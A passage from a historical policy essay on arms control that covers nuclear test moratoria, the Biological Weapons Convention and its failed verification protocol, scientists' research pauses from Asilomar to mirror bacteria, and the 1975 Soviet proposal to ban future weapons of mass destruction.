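The Soviet Union stopped testing again in 1991, and France and the United States followed in 1992. Britain had to stop as well because it used the American test site. France broke its moratorium with a final series in 1995 and 1996, and China tested until July 1996.

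That September the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, including those underground. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia. Limits on testing have therefore depended mostly on the voluntary moratoria. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

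This pause has lasted about ten times as long as the one that began in 1958. One reason is that a worldwide network of sensors, set up under the 1996 treaty, now monitors for explosions. The older nuclear powers also had less need to test, because they had already set off more than 2,000 explosions between them and could simulate many of the effects on computers. Cleobury argues that moratoria grow stronger with age, because breaking a long-established one does more political damage to the country that breaks it.

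The United States tried the same approach in space. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, scattering more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. The following April the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of this kind. Other governments made the same pledge, and in December 2022 the General Assembly called on every country to do so, with 155 votes in favour.

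Four countries have destroyed satellites with missiles, and of these only the United States had made the pledge by the end of that year. Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained. Cleobury says that no country opposes the idea in principle and that some don't want to support an American initiative. But Russia and China also made the substantive complaint that the pledge did not restrict the weapons themselves. The United States had shot down a satellite in 2008 and could stop testing without losing much. Still, the pledge is one of the easier military promises to check, because a destructive test leaves debris that anyone with a good radar can see.

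### The position in late 2026

The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review it. The latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that a sentence about Iran was a major obstacle. The United States insisted that the document say Iran could never seek a nuclear weapon. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its IAEA-safeguarded nuclear facilities.

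The five recognised nuclear powers quarrelled over much else but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure partly on the war with Iran and partly on the five powers' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously.

New START had expired in February, and at the conference Russia and China urged the United States to accept a Russian proposal to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. The United States wanted talks that included China. China replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibilities onto others.

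The norm against testing is also under strain. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume tests, and President Trump accused Russia and China of already conducting them, which both deny. American officials say China carried out a very small explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes the seismic evidence as inconclusive. Inspections could help settle the matter, but the test-ban treaty provides for them only once it is in force.

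Support for a ban on testing remains broad. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that a 179th country recently ratified the test-ban treaty. Russia blames the United States for keeping the treaty from entering into force, although Russia withdrew its own ratification in 2023. At the May conference, most countries resisted an American attempt to delete support for the treaty from the draft. No country has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 2017.

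### What the two-class system costs

In 2017, 122 countries voted for a total ban on nuclear weapons, a treaty that prohibits anyone from having them. It entered into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed country has joined, so it has not removed any warheads.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty could take effect without solving the problem that defeated Baruch, because the countries with bombs did not have to give them up first. It also gave the strongest countries a reason to enforce its rules, which protected their advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this kind of club. The treaty has probably prevented more bombs than a total ban without the nuclear powers could have.

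This arrangement puts other countries at a permanent disadvantage. If they break their promise, they may face sanctions or worse, while the nuclear powers can put off disarmament for decades without penalty. India has long called the arrangement discriminatory and given that as a reason for staying out. Ukraine gave up the warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, including from Russia, which later invaded. Cases like this make it harder to persuade other countries that they will be safe without nuclear weapons.

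The cut-off date is another problem with copying the treaty for a new weapon. China first tested a bomb in October 1964, a little over two years before the deadline, and gained a recognised right to keep its arsenal. India tested in 1974 and could have joined only by giving up the option of having nuclear weapons. If governments expect the next weapon to be handled in the same way, they have a strong reason to build it before the rules are written.

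## The Biological Weapons Convention: a total ban without inspectors, 1969 to 2026

Talks on the atomic bomb stalled over who would disarm first, but the United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the country would renounce all biological weapons, lethal or incapacitating, and keep only defensive research. The army's programme was working at the time. Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, rate American capabilities as advanced, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that the programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort.

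Nixon's advisers doubted biological weapons were worth keeping. Germs take days to make anyone ill, their effects depend on the weather, and an epidemic may spread to the side that started it. The United States could already deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Some advisers also worried that poorer countries would learn from American success how to get a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The public had also turned against the army's work after thousands of sheep died near its Utah test site in 1968, following a nerve gas trial. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of biological weapons, but Nixon overruled them.

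The announcement did not cover toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and chemists can sometimes copy. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, credits him with persuading Nixon to give up toxins too, in February 1970. The United States destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years.

Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone in 1969 because it saw little chance of banning chemical weapons soon. The Soviet Union insisted on dealing with both together until March 1971. That August, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975.

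Nixon's decision also helps explain why the treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union had long refused to let foreigners inspect its territory, and the American government had little reason to insist on inspections. It had already given up its own biological weapons, so joining the treaty would not make it give up anything it still planned to keep, even if the Soviet Union cheated.

This history partly supports Royse's complaint about the balloon ban, that states give up only weapons they don't need. Unlike drifting balloons, germ weapons were useful, since they had worked in field trials, but a country with thousands of nuclear warheads could do without them.

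### What Article I covers

In the convention's central promise, reproduced in *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), members undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain what its two clauses describe. "Never" rules out the kind of reservation that had let parties to the Geneva Protocol keep germs for retaliation. The list of forbidden activities omits research, which is hard to separate from medicine, and use, which the Geneva Protocol already prohibited. Members declared in 1996 that the convention bans use as well.

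The first clause covers the germs and poisons themselves, which it describes as "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production", so a toxin made by a chemist counts as much as one from a plant. It does not list diseases. A member breaks the rule by holding agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. For example, a vaccine company can keep a small sample of anthrax bacteria, but it would have no medical reason to keep a tonne.

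The second clause bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. It makes no exception for small quantities, so even one germ bomb violates it. An ordinary crop sprayer is lawful because its makers did not design it to spread disease.

Together the clauses form the convention's general-purpose criterion, which handles the problem of definition better than any earlier weapons ban did. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of a series of daily reports from the negotiations, explains that the criterion extends to pathogens and toxins nobody has discovered yet. A state that engineers a new virus as a weapon breaks the convention at once, with no amendment needed.

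The same wording limits what the convention can do about dangerous science. Some biologists fear mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. The convention bars states from making them as weapons, but it would not stop a laboratory from making them out of curiosity, however great the risk of an accident.

The word "protective" has also caused disputes. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how well it worked. American officials called the work defensive. Critics replied that the second clause has no exception for defensive work, and that the United States would hardly have accepted the same excuse from another country.

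### Complaints to the Security Council

Members that suspect a violation can ask for consultations. If that fails, they can complain to the UN Security Council, which may order an investigation that all members must cooperate with. But each of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself or an ally. Three of them, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, were also the convention's depositaries, the governments that keep its records.

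No member used this procedure for almost fifty years, until Russia did in 2022, alleging that the United States was running military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation that November. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members of the Council abstained. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) describes Russia's claims about the laboratories as disinformation. The procedure does little to settle such accusations, because a guilty great power can block an inquiry and there is no standing body of inspectors to clear an innocent one.

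The UN Secretary-General can separately investigate reports that someone has used biological or chemical weapons, but not reports that a country is only making or storing them.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. After signing the convention, it expanded the work into the largest such programme in history. Common estimates are that it employed about 60,000 people at dozens of sites by the late 1980s. Its weapons included smallpox, which the World Health Organization had declared eradicated in 1980.

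In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The United States raised the matter in March 1980, during the members' first conference to review the convention. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but the convention gave outsiders no right to inspect it. Some well-informed people believed the Soviet account, and Meselson thought it plausible for years.

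Stronger evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a large offensive programme. The American and British governments confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private and won permission to visit four sites in January 1991. The visitors left convinced that the work was not peaceful, but their hosts still insisted that it was. A more senior official, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account of the programme.

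Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted in 1992 that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had come from military work, and ordered an end to the programme. Meselson led a team to the city that year to investigate. They interviewed families, studied medical records and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of the military laboratory on one particular day. The team identified 66 deaths, but New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* gives a figure of more than 100.

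In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites. They exchanged visits to civilian facilities, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the arrangement collapsed in the mid-1990s. According to New Paradigms Forum, Vladimir Putin went back to denying that the Soviet programme had ever existed. The American government believes Russia still has an offensive programme, Russia denies it, and outsiders have not been able to determine who is right.

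An accident and two defectors exposed all of this, rather than the convention itself, and Yeltsin's admission came twenty years after the Soviet Union signed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five international agreements, treats the case as evidence that the system relied too much on states to report on themselves.

### Iraq

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after losing the Gulf War. It built its biological weapons between those dates, when it had promised to observe the convention but was not yet a full member. The ceasefire terms forced it to accept UN inspectors, who could go almost anywhere in the country and demand documents. No arms control treaty had given inspectors such wide powers.

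Even so, the inspectors needed more than four years. Iraq at first denied ever having biological weapons. The inspectors found that the country had bought far more than its hospitals and laboratories could plausibly need. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. The following month Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents. The inspectors demolished the main production plant in 1996.

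The inspectors had applied much the same test as Article I by asking whether the quantities had a peaceful justification. This suggests that outsiders can check a general-purpose criterion if they have enough access and time, but few governments would accept such inspections unless they had just lost a war.

The inspectors left Iraq at the end of 1998. Over the next four years the American and British governments came to believe that Iraq had restarted its biological programme, partly on the word of an informant who had made up his story. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no sign of such weapons, but they had not finished their work when the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in the early 1990s and had abandoned the programme by 1996. Governments had misjudged Iraq when they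 had no inspectors there, as they had when they missed the Soviet Union's huge programme.

### The protocol that failed

The revelations of the early 1990s persuaded many governments that the convention needed verification. A group of government experts met in 1992 and 1993 to examine 21 possible measures. They concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could be useful. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a complete draft of about 200 pages.

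Under the draft, governments would have made annual declarations about their most relevant facilities, including biological defence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new international organisation would have sent staff to some of these sites, chosen at random, to check the declarations. It could also have asked for a visit to clear up anything unclear. If one member accused another of a violation, an executive council of member states could have approved an investigation at short notice, including at undeclared sites.

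Several governments tried out such visits. Canada and the Netherlands ran a trial inspection of a large vaccine plant, and Britain held practice inspections that included a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The visiting teams toured the buildings, interviewed staff and examined records, while managers tried to protect commercial secrets by covering equipment or limiting access to certain rooms. The British reported that inspectors could learn a good deal about a site's real purpose without exposing those secrets. The trials were a fair test of whether companies could accept inspections, but a much weaker test of whether inspectors could catch a violator, because the hosts were cooperating and had no weapons work to hide.

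On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no changes to it would help. The United States argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. The world has thousands of sites that could do forbidden work, most of them legitimate, and a government running a secret programme would not declare it. Visits would still have revealed information about the companies and defence laboratories that obeyed the rules. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, notes that the US government was worried about its defensive research and confidential business information. The government also feared pressure to loosen its export controls, which some developing countries wanted the protocol to restrict.

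Supporters answered that nobody expected the protocol to prove a country innocent. A government planning to cheat would have had to lie in its declarations every year, keep its story consistent through random visits, and worry about a sudden investigation. The trials suggested that companies could protect their secrets, and American chemical companies had accepted international inspections since 1997. Some supporters were especially annoyed because negotiators had already weakened the draft to meet American objections.

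Both sides were partly right. The protocol would probably not have exposed a great power determined to cheat, since the 1991 visits had settled so little. It might well have helped to expose violations by smaller countries and to clear innocent ones. The United States judged the protocol by whether it could verify compliance, which even its supporters did not claim it could do.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that besides American opposition, the talks suffered from long disputes over business secrets, biological defence and export controls. These disputes were made worse by the fact that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon. But it was the United States that effectively ended the talks, and in December 2001 it tried to end the negotiators' mandate as well. Members did not return to serious talks on verification for two decades.

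### Did the ban work anyway?

The darkest reading of this history is that an unverified ban helped a violator hide its cheating. The Soviet Union had the good reputation of a member, and even of a depositary, while it built more biological weapons than anyone ever had. Countries that complied could not lawfully match its arsenal.

But the Soviet programme was decades older than the ban, so the ban did not cause it, and Nixon had already decided to disarm, so the United States did not give up its weapons because of the ban. The cheating also gave the Soviet Union no clear advantage in the Cold War, since the United States could still have answered a germ attack with nuclear weapons. A smaller country without a nuclear deterrent would have had more to fear from a neighbour that cheated.

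The convention also made the Soviet programme illegal. Under the Geneva Protocol alone, the Soviet Union could have stockpiled biological weapons openly and promised not to use them first. Because the convention banned possession, Britain and the United States could demand an explanation in 1990, and Yeltsin had to disown the programme.

A more favourable reading is that the ban kept most countries from developing biological weapons. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) calls it an underlying success that these weapons never became as widespread as many feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. The introduction to the essay by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), cites a study of the 44 countries suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915. Of these, 18 probably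 never had a programme, three only considered one, and 23 had one or probably did.

Most of the 23 had given up their programmes by the time they joined the convention. As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, some may have joined because they had already lost interest in the weapons. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* describes them as devastating and cheap, but slow, unpredictable and unlikely to be useful to most states. But the Soviet Union wanted them badly even though it had all the nuclear weapons it could use, so a lack of military value can't be the whole explanation.

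The effect on scientists is harder to measure but may matter more. The convention requires its members to prohibit biological weapons within their own territory, and many have made working on them a crime. In several countries a physicist can have an open and respected career designing nuclear warheads, but no government now admits to employing biologists to design weapons. A country starting a programme would have to recruit people willing to break the law and give up any public credit for their work. The Soviet Union did recruit such people, but two senior scientists exposed its programme.

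On balance, the evidence favours the second reading for most countries and the first for a great power determined to have the weapon. The ban seems to have discouraged countries that were only mildly tempted, but it could not stop one that was strongly tempted, and it took a long time to discover what that country was doing. Some countries may still be cheating. The US government's *Remarks to the 2021 Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties* (2021) said that some states continued to have sophisticated biological weapons programmes.

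### New talks on verification

The convention still has almost no staff. A support unit with about four posts helps members organise meetings and collects their voluntary reports on their laboratories and defensive research, which are called confidence-building measures. Only a little over half the members file these reports each year. Members pay roughly $2 million a year for the convention as a whole. By comparison, the organisation that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention has about 500 staff and spends more than €80 million a year.

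In 2022 members agreed to set up a working group on strengthening the convention and to put verification on the agenda for the first time since 2001. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block its report.

On 23 September 2025, President Trump surprised the convention's other members by telling the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce it by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. Fluegel reports that experts disagreed about how useful AI would be, but that none expected it to solve verification alone. Software might search published research and other open sources for signs of a secret programme, or help governments fill in their annual reports. It would still have trouble inferring a government's intentions from equipment that has both peaceful and hostile uses. Fluegel nevertheless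 saw an opening, because the United States had long resisted verification.

Little came of it. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, written by a longtime observer of the negotiations, records that the White House published no plan and the American delegation submitted no paper to the working group in December 2025. The United States held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December instead. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, suggested there that AI could improve the annual reports, flag worrying research and help screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI. The speakers also avoided a campaigner's questions about how anyone would know such a system worked.

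The American position in 2026 has been hard to reconcile with the speech. At the February session, the United States proposed that future talks on verification cover only the basic ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, some because they also want to check whether rich countries are sharing peaceful technology as the convention requires. In August, American delegates questioned references to "legally-binding" measures. Critics of voluntary measures had argued in February that every effective verification system is legally binding.

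The group's draft report contains no verification system. It proposes that the next review conference, in 2027, set up another group to discuss one.

The draft is more ambitious about new technology. It would create a permanent mechanism for scientists to advise members on relevant developments. At present members formally review the science at conferences about every five years. In August negotiators agreed that a review group should report to them every year. In February they had argued over whether the experts must reach consensus and whether only a full review conference could start a study of a new topic. These details would largely decide whether the mechanism could keep up with advances in biology. When the August session opened, the chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, pointed to recent reports of AI designing viruses never seen in nature.

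By the end of that session delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had five working days left. Most delegations broadly supported the draft, but Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions. Export controls remained among the hardest subjects, as they had been in the 1990s. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". A few delegates were wondering whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, suggested the Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice.

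The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on the report that week (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). He also listed what the convention still lacks after more than fifty years, including any way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

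## Scientists' pauses on their own research, 1974 to 2026

A group of American biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop some of their experiments on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. They were worried about accidents rather than weapons. Governments were still ratifying the Biological Weapons Convention at the time, and it does not restrict research.

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the controversy to experiments that two graduate students planned in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. The laboratory worked with a monkey virus that can cause tumours. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, feared that the virus's genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and human intestines, and endanger staff. Berg held off on the experiments because he couldn't be sure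 that Pollack was wrong.

By the summer of 1973 researchers had given *E. coli* a working gene for resistance to an antibiotic. The following July Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They asked only for caution with other animal DNA, and their request did not cover most biological research. They conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

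Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first of its kind in the history of science.

### Graded containment

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to end the moratorium. They concluded that most of the work could proceed under four levels of precautions, matched to the estimated risk (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*). The lowest level required researchers to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench, while the highest required them to work behind airlocks and shower on the way out. The riskier experiments also required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

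The scientists still deferred a few experiments, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous germs. They expected to revise all of these judgments as they learned more.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in July 1976, and other countries issued their own. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that the European Molecular Biology Organization helped to shape the rules on both sides of the Atlantic. Within a few years the dangers looked minimal, and NIH loosened its guidelines. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and remove unnecessary requirements for low-risk work (NIH, 2026).

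The moratorium may not have prevented any harm. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Berg still thought the moratorium was worthwhile because it won the public's trust and prevented restrictive laws. Nobody can test what would have happened without it, but it delayed only a narrow set of experiments, by about seven months.

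### Why the moratorium held

Few laboratories could do the work in 1974. The letter mentioned "several groups" that were planning it, and most of their leaders knew one another. If a scientist had broken the moratorium and published the result, colleagues would probably have noticed.

NIH also funded the vast majority of American recombinant DNA projects, so it could punish violators by withholding money. Commercial interests were only beginning to appear. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and the NIH guidelines did not bind private companies. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified as safe. They destroyed the material and started again, but the episode suggests that voluntary restraint would have been harder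 to maintain a few years later.

The letter also stated that the deferral would last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading, and it called for an international meeting early in 1975. That date was close enough for a researcher with a promising experiment to accept the delay. Unlike the Hague balloon ban, which also had a fixed term but simply ran out, the moratorium required the biologists to meet and agree on what would replace it.

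Berg doubted that the method would work for later disputes, such as those over embryonic stem cells, because economic interests and deep ethical disagreement made a similar consensus unlikely. In 1974 the warning came from the researchers themselves, who settled the matter before a permanent opposition had formed.

### Bird flu and the funding pause

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic, but critics thought the experiments might cause one. That December an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave important details out of the teams' papers.

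Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012. It covered experiments likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, along with work on the viruses the two teams had already made. Testing of natural strains continued. The board changed its mind in March and both papers appeared in full that year, but the pause lasted until January 2013, when the researchers ended it for countries whose governments had settled their rules. American-funded scientists waited a little longer for the US government to settle its own. *Mirror Life*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, notes that a series of American policies on such research followed.

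The next pause came from the government. In 2014 staff at an American government laboratory were exposed to anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals through the air. It could only ask scientists with existing grants to stop. The pause did not cover privately funded work or most testing of natural strains.

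The pause halted 21 projects, but NIH later let ten resume as exceptions. In 2016 NIH staff questioned a project in which EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology were making hybrid bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth argued that the pause did not apply, and NIH agreed, on condition that the work stop if a hybrid grew much better than its parent virus. Officials therefore had to predict the result of an experiment to decide whether the pause covered it.

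The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such proposals. By early 2019 the reviewers had approved flu projects at Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories. The two pauses delayed research and led to new procedures. Nobody can say what the cancelled experiments would have produced, so it is unknown whether the pauses prevented an accident.

### The American order of May 2025

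The Covid-19 pandemic made the argument much angrier, because some people believe the virus came from a laboratory and others that it came from animals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function", work that makes a germ more harmful. The White House missed the 120-day deadline for a permanent policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

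The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), finally released in July, denies federal money to any research with a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, if that outcome could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, helping it evade immunity and recreating an extinct one. Earlier American rules relied partly on lists of named germs, but this policy covers any germ. In this respect it resembles a treaty's general-purpose criterion, except that it depends on an experiment's likely result instead of its purpose.

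Work that only might have such a result can go ahead if an independent board decides it falls outside the ban. The policy does not prohibit developing essential medicines or, in most cases, research done purely on computers. It does not cover laboratories that take no federal money, and the government acknowledges that stopping their work would require a new law. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

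The director of NIH called this the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Scientists had mixed reactions. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to frighten researchers away from studying infectious disease altogether. An officer of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

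The critics' best evidence is the work that agencies suspended in 2025. Huxiu counts 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies also stopped some work on antibodies. These projects will stay suspended until agencies issue their own guidance, due in mid-November 2026, and the review system is in place. The scientists affected have already waited much longer than Berg's colleagues did, and they had no say in when the suspension would end.

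### Mirror bacteria

The policy's definition of a more harmful germ has a footnote that adds "creation of mirror organisms". No such organism exists.

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and most medicines work by recognising the usual forms, so they might fail against a mirror bacterium, and natural predators might not attack it.

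On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through the environment with little to stop them. A 299-page technical report supported the warning. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that the group asked funders not to fund research on mirror bacteria and scientists to pause it. The group exempted research on individual mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

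As in 1974, some of the people who gave the warning had a stake in the research. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that several had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. In 2019 the US government awarded nearly $4 million for attempts to design and build mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

But the new request had no end date. The scientists asked that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who joined the call, told Michigan Public (2025) that the first Asilomar meeting had dealt with combining properties of existing organisms, which she thought was very different from engineering something unknown in nature. Graded containment would also suit mirror bacteria poorly if a single escape could be irreversible.

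Few researchers defend making a mirror bacterium. The title of Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, comes from the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said that almost everyone agrees on this. Critics mostly object to banning work now. The scientists who issued the warning think mirror bacteria are impossible with current technology and probably at least a decade away, so a ban would restrict real research because of a distant and uncertain danger. Some scientists also doubt that a mirror bacterium could find enough food to thrive. The technical report concluded that it probably could, but nobody can safely test that by making one.

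Chemists who study mirror molecules worry about where a ban on mirror organisms would begin. The finished organism is easy to define, but the steps towards it are also useful for making drugs. Banning the early steps would stop a good deal of harmless chemistry, but banning only the last step might come too late, because many laboratories could complete it by then. A workshop at the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, discussed which milestones might need controls.

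Mirror bacteria are an unusually favourable case for an early ban. The scientists who issued the warning believe that nobody is now trying to make them, and several American funders have refused to pay for such work. Governments have little military reason to want an organism that would also attack their own people and crops. Even so, Huxiu reports that no government had passed a law against making mirror bacteria by September 2026. The American policy withholds funding but does not prohibit the work.

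RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that prevention is the only reliable defence, because knowledge of how to reproduce a working mirror organism could spread quickly. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports a possible way to detect mirror life. Detection could help after an escape, but if RAND is right about prevention, it would come too late to undo the damage.

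### Pauses and treaties compared

Scientists can pause much faster than governments can agree on a treaty. The flu researchers stopped within weeks of the advisory board's request, while the Biological Weapons Convention took more than five years to go from Britain's first proposal to entry into force. Scientists can also end a pause easily if the danger turns out to be small, as they did in the 1970s.

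A pause can also restrict work that the convention allows, such as making mirror bacteria out of curiosity. But it relies on scientists who care about their grants and their standing among colleagues, and a single scientist who doesn't can break it. *Trust in Science* compares the 1974 moratorium with leading scientists' calls in 2015 to ban the editing of human embryos that would become children. In 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese researcher, announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison, a penalty his colleagues had no power to impose.

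A pause by scientists does not cover secret state programmes. The organisers of Asilomar kept biological warfare off the agenda, partly because they thought the convention already dealt with it, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). The Soviet Union sent three scientists to the meeting while it was planning to use recombinant DNA in secret weapons work. Its military laboratories did not depend on NIH grants or need to publish their results. The convention did not stop them either, but it gave other governments a legal basis for complaint.

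For mirror bacteria, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could lead to government regulation. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises the United States to start work on laws and treaties at the same time, because these take so long. The scientists' pause has probably allowed time for this work, since the technology is still years away.

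## The Soviet proposal to ban all future weapons of mass destruction, 1975 to 2026

In September 1975, the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against all new weapons of mass destruction that science might make possible. The official definition of that term came from the UN Commission for Conventional Armaments, which decided in August 1948 to deal with all arms except weapons of mass destruction and so had to define them. *New Types and Systems of WMD* (Zaleski, 2011), a history by a former UN disarmament official, reproduces the definition. It covers atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, as well as "any weapons developed in the future which have characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to these.

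The commission only wanted to divide work between committees, so a rough boundary was enough. A rough boundary works much less well in a treaty that one country may accuse another of breaking. An atomic bomb can destroy a city, while a small gas attack may kill a handful of people, so a future weapon could be comparable to one and very different from the other.

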